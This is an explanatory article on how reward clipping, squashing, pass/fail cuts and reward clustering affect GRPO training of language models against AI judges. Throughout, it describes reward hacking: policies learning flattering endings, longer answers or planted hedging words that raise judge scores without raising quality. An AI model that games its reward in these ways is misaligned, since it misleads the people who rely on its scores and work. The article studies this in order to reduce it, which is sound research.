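# Pass/fail, capped and coarse rewards versus fine-grained judge scores in training language models

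## How a judge's score becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward answers more probable. Where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic and much of coding, the reward is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. No program can check a letter of condolence or an explanation of a diagnosis, so for such tasks developers often have a second AI model score the answers. This model's scores tend to be fine-grained, such as 8.1 for one answer and 8.3 for the next.

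Developers can train on those numbers directly or make them coarser first, by capping them, squashing them into a narrow range, sorting them into a few grades or reducing them to pass and fail. A difference of 0.2 between two answers may reflect only a quirk of the scoring model, which a model in training can learn to exploit. Coarsening can shrink or erase that difference, but the difference may also reflect a real gap in quality that would be useful for training.

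### Policy, judge and gold score

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For a given prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts probability from some answers to others. The *judge* is whatever scores the answers during training. It may be an ordinary language model with a prompt such as "grade this answer from 0 to 10", or a *reward model*, which is a network that developers train on comparisons between pairs of answers. A reward model outputs one unbounded number per answer. That number has no natural zero or unit, so an output of 3 means little except that the answer ranks above one that scored 1.

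Neither kind of judge measures quality itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective. To tell whether a policy is actually improving, developers need a *gold score*. This is the best available measure of true quality, which they keep out of training and use only to check the judge. *Reward hacking* occurs when training raises the judge's score while the gold score stays flat or falls.

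Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the gold reward, $B$ collects the judge's biases (for example, towards length or flattery) and $\epsilon$ is random error. Reward hacking means that the average of $B$ rises over training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ does not. Random error makes updates erratic, but it favours no particular kind of answer and tends to cancel over many samples. Bias, however, depends on features that the policy can learn to reproduce. In one experiment, the researchers rigged a judge to add a bonus whenever an answer praised itself, and trained a small Qwen model against it. The rigged score kept climbing while the score without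 the bonus levelled off or fell.

### One GRPO step

Much of the research on this question uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). An older algorithm, PPO, compares each result with a baseline predicted by a second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaced that network with a simpler baseline, the average reward of several answers to the same question.

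A step starts with one prompt, for which the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (eight is a common choice). The judge scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean $\bar r$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \eta}$$

The constant $\eta$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's *advantage*. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push, and an advantage of exactly zero gives no push in either direction.

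The same advantage applies to every token of the answer, so an update reinforces the whole answer and cannot single out the one sentence that earned an extra fraction of a point. That sentence becomes more common over training because it repeatedly appears in answers with higher advantages. Under GRPO, advantages depend only on how scores compare within the group. Adding a point to every score doesn't change them, and doubling every score or dividing it by ten changes them only slightly, through $\eta$.

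GRPO includes a step called clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability further once the change reaches a set limit. This is separate from the reward clipping described below.

### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose a judge scores a group of eight answers from 0 to 10 and gives them 8.1, 8.3, 8.2, 8.6, 4.0, 3.8, 8.4 and 4.1. The five high-scoring answers have the same gold score, and the one that got 8.6 differs from the other four only in its last line, which flatters the reader.

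The eight scores have a mean of 6.69 and a standard deviation of 2.11. If the developer instead passes every answer above 6 and fails the rest, the rewards are five ones and three zeros, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.48.

| Judge's score | Advantage from the raw score | Advantage after a cut at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | +0.67 | +0.77 |
| 8.3 | +0.76 | +0.77 |
| 8.2 | +0.72 | +0.77 |
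| 8.6 (flattering last line) | +0.90 | +0.77 |
| 4.0 | −1.27 | −1.29 |
| 3.8 | −1.37 | −1.29 |
| 8.4 | +0.81 | +0.77 |
| 4.1 | −1.22 | −1.29 |

(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by $G$. Some code divides by $G-1$, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes of its own, and every advantage then comes out about 6% smaller.)

Both columns achieve the main aim of making five answers more likely and three less likely, but they treat the 8.6 differently. With raw scores, this flattering answer receives +0.90, against an average of +0.74 for the other four good ones, so it is reinforced about 22% more strongly. That hardly matters in a single group, but over thousands of groups the repeated advantage makes flattering endings more common without anything else getting better. The cut removes this advantage completely because equal rewards give equal coefficients, which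 *MGE-PO* (2026) states as a general rule for 0/1 rewards. The cut also removes the difference between the 4.1 and the 3.8, about which the example has so far assumed nothing.

### Ways of making a score coarser

A coarse reward has few possible values, so many different answers tie. Some common treatments of a judge's score produce ties while others only shrink the gaps between scores, and this is the distinction that matters under GRPO.

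*Clipping* replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit, which ties those scores with one another and leaves the rest unchanged. With a ceiling of 8, the five good answers all score exactly 8.0, while the three weak ones keep their different scores. With a ceiling of 8.5, only the flattering answer's score changes. It drops to 8.5 and ties with no other score.

A *bounded transform* is a smooth function that squeezes scores into a fixed range and keeps their order. The usual example is the sigmoid, here $1/(1+e^{-(r-6)})$, which maps a score of 6 to 0.5 and very high scores to just under 1. It creates no exact ties, but it shrinks the gap between 8.1 and 8.6 from 0.5 points on the judge's scale to 0.04 on the new one, and the corresponding difference in advantage falls from 0.24 to 0.10.

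*Discretization* sorts scores into a small number of ordered grades. Answers within a grade tie, while answers on either side of a boundary end up a whole grade apart, which can backfire. If the developer rounds the scores to whole numbers, the 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4 all become 8, but the flattering answer becomes 9 and its advantage rises from +0.90 to +1.15. If the highest grade boundary were at 7, these answers would all tie.

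A *binary cut* is discretization with two grades, pass and fail, so all answers on the same side of the threshold tie. The threshold can be fixed, like the 6 above, or relative to the group. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the median score as the threshold in one of its comparison methods. With a median threshold, unlike a fixed one, some answers will normally fail however good the whole group is.

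### When every answer in the group is good

On a second prompt, the policy already does well. All eight answers are equally good, and their scores are 8.1, 8.3, 8.2, 8.6, 8.4, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.3. Again, the answer that scored 8.6 just ends with a flattering line.

The mean is 8.3 and the standard deviation is 0.14, a fifteenth of what it was in the first group. Dividing by such a small number gives the flattering answer an advantage of +2.12, more than twice what the same score got next to bad answers. The 8.1 gets −1.41, so GRPO pushes a good answer down harder than it pushed down the 3.8 in the first group. A half-point difference in scores, all of it judge error, now affects training as much as the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

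| Treatment | First group: advantage of the 8.6 / the 8.1 | All-good group: advantage of the 8.6 / the 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | +0.90 / +0.67 | +2.12 / −1.41 |
| Sigmoid centred on 6 | +0.83 / +0.73 | +2.01 / −1.54 |
| Rounding to whole numbers | +1.15 / +0.67 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| Clipping at 8 | +0.77 / +0.77 | 0 / 0 |
| Pass/fail at 6 | +0.77 / +0.77 | 0 / 0 |

The sigmoid row is perhaps the surprising one. In the first group the sigmoid took away more than half of the flattering answer's edge over the 8.1. In the all-good group it does almost nothing, because it shrinks all the gaps together and the division by the standard deviation then blows them back up. Only a tie survives that division. (A version of the algorithm without the division would treat the sigmoid very differently.)

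In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each reward as true utility plus error, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error has variance $\tau^2$. The variance of a group's rewards is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, which GRPO rescales to 1. The less the answers differ in quality, the larger the share of this variance that comes from error. In the all-good group, where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is zero, all of it does. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's update for a prompt that, other things equal, is inversely proportional to the reward variance on that prompt. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that judge error can flip the sign of an advantage once it is comparable to the answer's true distance from the group mean. That distance is zero for every answer in the all-good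 group, so the sign of each advantage there depends only on error.

Pass/fail rewards cannot produce this kind of blow-up. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{G}\right)}$, a formula that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works through for groups of different sizes. With eight answers, it is either zero or between 0.33 (one answer differs from the other seven) and 0.50 (an even split). In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that for groups of eight with 0/1 rewards, the scaling therefore stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. They find no such bound for fractional rewards. They trained models to recommend films and compared the recommendations with what Reddit users had suggested. If the reward is the share of users who named a title, and a group contains only one hit,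 that hit gets the same advantage whether one user in 40 named it or all 40 did. One of their runs with such averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a control on answer length, trained normally and did as well as the 0/1 version, so they present the blow-up as a worst case.

A variant called Dr. GRPO reduces this problem by dropping the division and using $r_i - \bar r$ alone. Advantages then range from −0.2 to +0.3 in the all-good group and from −2.89 to +1.91 in the first group, so trivial differences stay small relative to real ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model as judge. Without the division, the policy's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a reference model, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of a second benchmark, Arena-Hard.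 The division made little difference on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. These results fit their explanation reasonably well, though they trained one model per condition and used GPT-4o, itself a language model, to decide which answers won. As Lambert points out, dropping the division also reduces the weight of hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed. With pass/fail rewards, a lone success among eight answers gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. The flattering line also still gets a slightly higher reward than a plain ending, so the policy can still learn it, only more slowly.

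The binary reward has the opposite defect in the all-good group. Every answer passes, so every deviation from the mean is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt even after eight answers have been generated and judged. Tied groups can be common. In the film data, when each list of recommendations was scored 0 or 1 against a single user's suggestions, 55% of comparisons among eight lists gave no signal. The share fell to 12.4% when the researchers counted a hit on any user's suggestion, still scored 0 or 1, so the frequency of ties depends partly on what the reward counts as a pass. Another variant, DAPO, filters out the tied groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three algorithms as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation.

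### Error or information

The dispute over coarse rewards is about which score differences a given treatment removes and whether those differences were error or information. The removed differences can be calculated, as the tables show, but whether they were error depends on the judge and the task and can't be determined from the judge's scores. We assumed in the example that the gaps among the five good answers were error. If the answer scored 8.4 had contained a correct caveat that the answer scored 8.1 lacked, the same cut at 6 would have discarded a real improvement. Pass/fail can also hide useful differences among low scores. If the answer scored 4.1 gets halfway to a solution and the one scored 3.8 gets nowhere, a policy that mostly fails could use that difference.

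Ties can also reward bad answers as much as good ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that compressing a complex objective into a simple score puts different behaviours into the same class, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same reward. An empty answer that barely passes with a 6.5 from the judge would get the same 1 as the five good ones.

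Researchers take roughly four positions on this problem. Some, including Viswanathan and colleagues, would coarsen the reward. They argue that judges give different scores to equally good answers, that a policy can learn whatever causes the difference, and that using a few broad grades removes most of the difference with modest drawbacks. Others see extreme scores as the main danger and would cap or squash the reward, which preserves the order of ordinary answers. A third, more sceptical group argues that a policy can still exploit pass/fail rewards, because it can always raise its pass rate, if necessary by producing more of the bad answers that the judge wrongly passes. A fourth group would keep the fine grades because, in their view, small differences carry information the policy needs. Summing many yes/no items is one way to recover those differences. This group would rather improve the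 judge or change the normalization than discard the information.

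## The case for coarse grades

Most prompts have many equally good answers. A reward model outputs a continuous number, so it almost never gives two of these answers the same score. The differences in score must come from some feature other than quality. If the policy can learn to produce this feature, training will reinforce it and the policy will change without getting better. Viswanathan and colleagues develop this argument in detail and call a reward model *oversensitive* when it gives different scores to equally good answers.

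The argument only works if the differences come from bias rather than random error, and there is good reason to think many of them do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and new ones related to the styles of particular language models. Any of these biases can lead to different scores for two equally good answers, and a policy can easily learn to write longer or more flattering answers.

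Standard benchmarks mostly fail to detect the problem because they test whether a reward model can pick the one answer that is better than the others. A model can do well on such a test and still rank equally good answers arbitrarily. The best models agree with the labels 94% of the time on the original RewardBench and 84% on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025).

### A question with several right answers

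Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They scored eight names, six of them correct, with two popular reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. The table below shows the advantages that the Skywork scores would produce if seven of these names formed one GRPO group.

| Answer | Won in 2019? | Skywork V1 score | Advantage from this score | Advantage from a perfect 0/1 reward |
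|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | +1.39 | +0.63 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | +0.52 | +0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.81 | −1.58 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.58 |

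Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, yet their scores are 6.5 points apart. Djokovic and Farah are both correct answers, but their scores differ by 18 points, which is most of the range between the best and worst scores in the table. GRPO would make two of the five correct answers less likely, and it would penalize Farah slightly more than Sock, which is a wrong answer.

A policy trained on these scores would probably learn to answer "Djokovic", which does no harm on this question. But training could also strengthen the policy's preference for whatever raised his score (perhaps his fame) on prompts where that preference leads away from the right answer.

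### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures to replace the single accuracy figure. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, so it is 1 minus the rate of oversensitivity. Since continuous scores almost never match exactly, both measures include a tolerance $\epsilon$, and any gap no larger than $\epsilon$ counts as a tie. If $u$ is an answer's true quality and $r$ its score, then:

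$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = 1 - P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| > \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

On the eight Wimbledon names, at a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 gets ten of the twelve pairings of a winner with a non-winner right, a discriminative ability of 83.3%. Both errors involve Farah. Its specificity is only 25%. ArmoRM scores all eight names between 0.031 and 0.084, and at a tolerance of 0.008 its discriminative ability is 58.3% and its specificity is 18.7%.

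At zero tolerance, ordinary accuracy is a weighted sum of the two measures, and the weights depend on the proportions of equal and unequal answer pairs in the benchmark. If the benchmark has no equal pairs, accuracy equals discriminative ability, and oversensitivity does not affect it.

### Why a raw score cannot do well on both

Viswanathan and colleagues then show that a reward model can rank unequal answers perfectly and still be highly oversensitive. They assume that true quality comes in whole-number classes and that the score is a linear function of quality plus an error:

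$$r = s\,u + d + \eta$$

Here $s$ is the distance on the score scale between one quality class and the next, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is the error, which is assumed to be spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $+s/2$. An answer from a better class therefore always gets a higher score than one from a worse class.

Suppose that $a$ is one class better than $b$, and measure everything in units of $s$. The gap between their scores is $1 + \eta_a - \eta_b$. It fails to exceed the tolerance when $\eta_b - \eta_a$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. The difference between two evenly spread errors has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1, with its peak at zero, and the part of the triangle beyond $1-\epsilon$ has area $\epsilon^2/2$. So

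$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equally good, the gap is $|\eta_a - \eta_b|$, which exceeds $\epsilon$ when the difference falls in either tail of the same triangle. Together the tails have area $(1-\epsilon)^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability:

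| Tolerance (in units of $s$) | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average of the two is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon - \tfrac34\epsilon^2$, which peaks at 5/6 when $\epsilon = 2/3$. Now suppose that there are only two quality classes and the developer cuts the score halfway between them. Every good answer gets 1 and every bad answer gets 0, so both measures equal 100% at any tolerance below 1. The cut must fall between the classes, because a cut through the middle of a class would split half of the equal pairs in it.

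The 5/6 limit depends on the error filling the whole space between classes. If the error never exceeded a quarter of the gap $s$, the raw score would reach 100% on both measures with a tolerance of half the gap. But GRPO applies no tolerance, and in a group of equally good answers it magnifies even tiny differences in score. This magnification seems to me the stronger reason to want exact ties, and it doesn't depend on the 5/6 figure.

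The assumption that quality comes in classes is more contestable. Viswanathan and colleagues defend it by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers. Specificity depends on this assumption, because if quality were continuous, no two answers would be exactly equal and there would be no pairs from which to compute it. Those who want to keep fine grades would reject the assumption for many tasks.

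### When the error is larger than the gap

The Wimbledon scores don't meet the condition that error be smaller than the gap between classes. Farah won but scores below Sock, who didn't, so no cutoff on the Skywork scale separates all winners from all non-winners. A cutoff between −15.4 and −18.8 comes closest, but it would wrongly class Farah as a non-winner.

In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues replace the bounded error with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one, which is occasionally large. The outcome then depends on $\rho = s/\sigma$, the gap between classes divided by the standard deviation of the error. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the raw score puts the better answer on top with probability $\Phi(\rho/\sqrt2)$ at zero tolerance. A cut at the midpoint does so with probability $\Phi(\rho/2)^2$. The remaining pairs include ties as well as reversals, and their formulas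 make it possible to separate the two:

| $\rho$ | Raw score: right order / reversed | Midpoint cut: right order / tied / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% / 0.2% | 95.5% / 4.4% / 0.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% / 7.9% | 70.8% / 26.7% / 2.5% |
| 1 | 76.0% / 24.0% | 47.8% / 42.7% / 9.5% |

With noisy scores, the cut loses many correct comparisons, but it turns most of them into ties and removes more than half of the reversals. Discriminative ability counts a tie as a failure, so it makes the cut look somewhat worse than it is. However, noise also makes the cut give equal answers different grades, exactly as often as it ties unequal ones, so at $\rho = 2$ it separates 26.7% of equal pairs, each time by a full grade.

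Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the midpoint cut still does better than the raw score on the average of the two measures, for every $\rho$ and every tolerance below 1. At the tolerance most favourable to the raw score, however, the advantage is only about 1.2 percentage points when $\rho \approx 1.2$, and it approaches zero as the reward model becomes nearly perfect.

A bigger problem is that the error isn't really random. Viswanathan and colleagues say in a footnote that $\eta$ is a learnable function of the answer and looks random only across a sample of answers from a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. If adding a flattering paragraph raises a wrong answer's score above the cutoff, the policy can learn to add one and get the full reward meant for right answers. The proofs compare pairs of answers from a fixed distribution, so they don't show how often this would happen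 once the policy adapts.

### Turning scores into grades

In practice, nobody knows where the quality classes lie, and the boundaries may differ from prompt to prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore estimate them separately for each group of answers with a method they call *reward clustering*. It works as follows:

1. The reward model scores each answer in four passes with *dropout*, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The scores differ slightly between passes, and their spread gives an estimate $\hat\sigma_i$ of how uncertain the score is.
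2. For every pair of answers, the algorithm calculates the probability that their scores lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other. It treats each score as Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$, so the difference between two scores has mean $\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j$ and variance $\hat\sigma_i^2 + \hat\sigma_j^2$.
3. Hierarchical clustering starts with every answer in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters. The algorithm judges a merger by the least similar pair it would bring together (*complete linkage*), so a chain of small gaps can't join two distant answers. In the final clusters, every pair must have a probability above a threshold $p^*$ of being within $\Delta$.
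4. The algorithm sorts the clusters by their mean score and numbers them in order. These whole numbers become the rewards.

For Skywork V1, they set $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. Suppose the dropout passes gave every Wimbledon name in the table a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure). Two names could then share a grade if their scores were no more than about 7.6 points apart. The algorithm would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the top grade, and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis in the bottom one. This would remove the false ranking among the top three. But clustering can't correct a score that is wrong by more than the distance between grades, so two right answers would tie with two wrong ones, and Cabal's advantage would fall from −0.38 to −0.87.

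Strangely, the method also makes uncertain scores less likely to tie, because greater uncertainty lowers the probability that two scores lie within $\Delta$ of each other. With a standard deviation of 6, even two identical Skywork scores would have only a 76% chance of being within 10 points, so the algorithm would not tie them. The choice of $\Delta$ probably matters much more than the dropout estimates. In a test on Skywork V1, changing the number of passes from 3 to 12 had almost no effect on either measure.

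That choice requires some human judgement. Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, whose answers they had sorted into classes of equal quality. They settled on a $\Delta$ of 10 for both Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's scores on the Wimbledon question span less than 0.08, so unless the dropout passes disagreed a lot, all eight names would get the same grade and the policy would learn nothing from them.

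Clustering needs no new reward model, which is an advantage over methods that retrain one on graded labels. But it needs access to the network's internals, so a developer who buys scores from a closed model could not use it in this form. Training also takes about 15% longer, with average throughput over six runs falling from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

### Results on tied answers

RewardBench 2 has a subset called Ties, whose prompts can have several correct answers. Its usual score combines two tests. Accuracy requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one. Margin requires the gap between the worst correct answer and the best incorrect one to exceed the spread among the correct answers. *RewardBench 2* explains that the aim is for training to push harder towards correctness than towards less variety among correct answers. A reward model can pass both tests and still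 be fairly oversensitive to differences among correct answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues instead measured discriminative ability and specificity on this subset. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equal, and likewise all incorrect answers. They rescaled each prompt's scores and used a tolerance of 0.10, which gave the raw scores their best result in most settings. The table gives discriminative ability, then specificity, as percentages.

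| Reward model | Raw score | Clipping the extreme 20% | Cut at the median | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 99.0 / 44.2 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 93.0 / 33.1 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Clustering improved the average of the two measures for all four reward models, from 70.8 to 74.9 for Skywork V1 and from 69.2 to 80.6 for GRM. Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering didn't help, so the gain comes from the ties that clustering creates. These results don't support pass/fail rewards in general, since a cut at the median had a lower average than the raw score for every model. A median cut passes half the answers regardless of how many are good.

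Clustering causes a modest loss for the two Skywork models when counted by pairs. The loss looks much larger on the benchmark's own accuracy test, where a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt. On that test, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Neither measure is obviously right for training, since GRPO can still learn from a group in which only some right answers tie with wrong ones. But the loss is hard to call small for GRM, which gained the most specificity.

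The Skywork V1 results are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives a specificity of 52.5% after clustering, while the appendix on dropout gives 43.6% for the same model with the same default of four passes. The raw figure is 42.4%, so the improvement is either ten points or about one.

### A planted preference for hedging

To test whether clustering limits reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They collected answers to prompts with precise, checkable instructions and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most of the training pairs, the answer marked as better was the one that followed the instructions. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct and the hedged one was marked as better. They then trained policies against these reward models,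 with three runs per condition.

Policies trained on raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse. In the 20% mixture, they also hedged more and more. In one example, the policies took the answer to a riddle to be a casino. By step 112, the policy trained on raw scores was writing sentences such as "It can be hard to get out of possibly due to". The policy trained on clustered scores was answering "I am a Casino" by step 64 and gave an identical answer at step 112. Policies trained on clustered scores still hedged somewhat, but their instruction-following did not get worse.

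Clipping did well in the 10% mixture and failed badly in the 20% one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping may sacrifice the main reward instead of containing the exploit. The result shows that a treatment can look safe with a mild bias and fail with a somewhat larger one. It would have been useful to test clustering with still heavier mixtures, since a strong enough preference for hedging should eventually move an answer up a grade.

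I find this the most convincing of their experiments because hedging was irrelevant to quality by design, so there is no doubt about what the policy exploited. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure how much useful detail clustering discards when small differences are real.

### Training on four existing reward models

The last experiment used the reward models as they were. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from sets of mathematics and instruction-following tasks and half from real user conversations. The training reward did not include a check of whether answers were correct. Afterwards, they used three benchmarks with checkable answers as the gold score: MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and IFEval (instruction-following).

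Viswanathan and colleagues ran every experiment with a weak and a strong *KL penalty*, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting model. Four reward models, three benchmarks and two penalties give 24 comparisons. Clustering was significantly better in 10 of them, with no significant difference in the other 14. On the paper's Hugging Face page, they summarise this by saying that clustering maintained or improved every reward model's ability to teach.

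Each MATH score is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty: raw | Weak penalty: clustered | Strong penalty: raw | Strong penalty: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
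| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The results reported as "no significant difference" include a drop in the mean from 51.6 to 33.4 for Skywork V2 with the strong penalty. The standard deviation of 28.3 is about what two runs near 50 and one near zero would give, and Viswanathan and colleagues attribute it to a single failed run in which the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. They note that the same failure affected training on raw scores. But three runs are too few to tell whether clustering makes it more or less common. With the weak penalty, Skywork V2 lost 2.3 points, which is more than either standard deviation and isn't counted as a regression only because the two intervals overlap.

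The ten improvements are harder to attribute to chance. If a difference counts as significant when intervals of one standard deviation don't overlap, chance alone might produce about two significant results among the 24 comparisons, in either direction. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only eight pairs of training conditions, each evaluated on three benchmarks.

Many of the largest gains on MATH came from reducing the damage done by training. Under the strong KL penalty, clustering raised ArmoRM's result from 20.8 to 45.1, still below the 47.2 that the model scored before any of this training. Under the weak penalty, clustering raised GRM's result from 39.5 to 45.9, also below the starting score. Keeping the raw scores and strengthening the penalty instead raised GRM's result to 48.5. The stronger penalty also helped more than clustering for both Skywork models,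 but not for ArmoRM.

All of these runs used the same base model and algorithm. Part of the benefit might disappear under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't magnify small differences in this way. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that coarse rewards may slow learning and so reduce a model's peak ability.

The choice of benchmarks also favours coarse grades. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and an answer either follows an instruction or doesn't, so two quality classes describe these tasks well. Half of the training prompts were open-ended conversations, where an answer can be better or worse by degrees, but none of the three benchmarks measures whether clustering made the policy worse at those.

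## The case for capped and squashed scores

Viswanathan and colleagues distrust small score differences anywhere on the judge's scale, while a second group of researchers worries mainly about high scores. A reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, and its scores become less trustworthy as training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those. These researchers would therefore limit how high the reward can go but keep the ranking of ordinary answers.

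### A short history of clipping

Reward clipping became common after 2015, when Mnih and colleagues used it to train DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 because points vary enormously from game to game, and without some limit no single step size works for all the games. They were not trying to prevent reward hacking. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examined a drawback of clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but both became 1 after clipping, so the agent had no reason to prefer ghosts. When the researchers replaced clipping with adaptive rescaling of the learning targets, the agent began to hunt ghosts.

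Clipping rewards helped in Time Pilot. The unclipped agent went straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped one shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Across 57 games, the unclipped agent did at least as well in 32. Its score was higher by a median of only 0.4% but a mean of 34%, so clipping must have lowered scores greatly in a few games and done little harm in most. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that this is because collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit many Atari games. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dominant method for handling unclipped rewards later became a squashing function that preserves their order.

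In Atari, the game score was itself the goal, so clipping away the difference between a ghost and a pellet removed only accurate information. When an AI judge gives the scores, clipping also removes some of the judge's error.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) applied a limit one step earlier, to the data that trained the reward model. A language model picked the less harmful of two answers, and the probabilities it gave them became training labels. When this model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60% improved them further. Without the clamp, the trained policies learned to give more extreme responses. The paper reports these effects as qualitative impressions, without measurements.

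Reward models usually treat the gap between two scores as the log-odds that the first answer is better. To fit a label of 99%, the reward model must score the two answers $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$ points apart, while a label of 60% requires a gap of only 0.4. The clamp therefore shrinks the gaps between scores but does not cap the scores themselves. It also turned most labels into either 40% or 60%. But when the language model chose without reasoning first, its own probabilities worked much better as labels than zeros and ones, so coarse labels are not better in general. Those probabilities were fairly well calibrated, whereas the ones that followed reasoning were badly overconfident.

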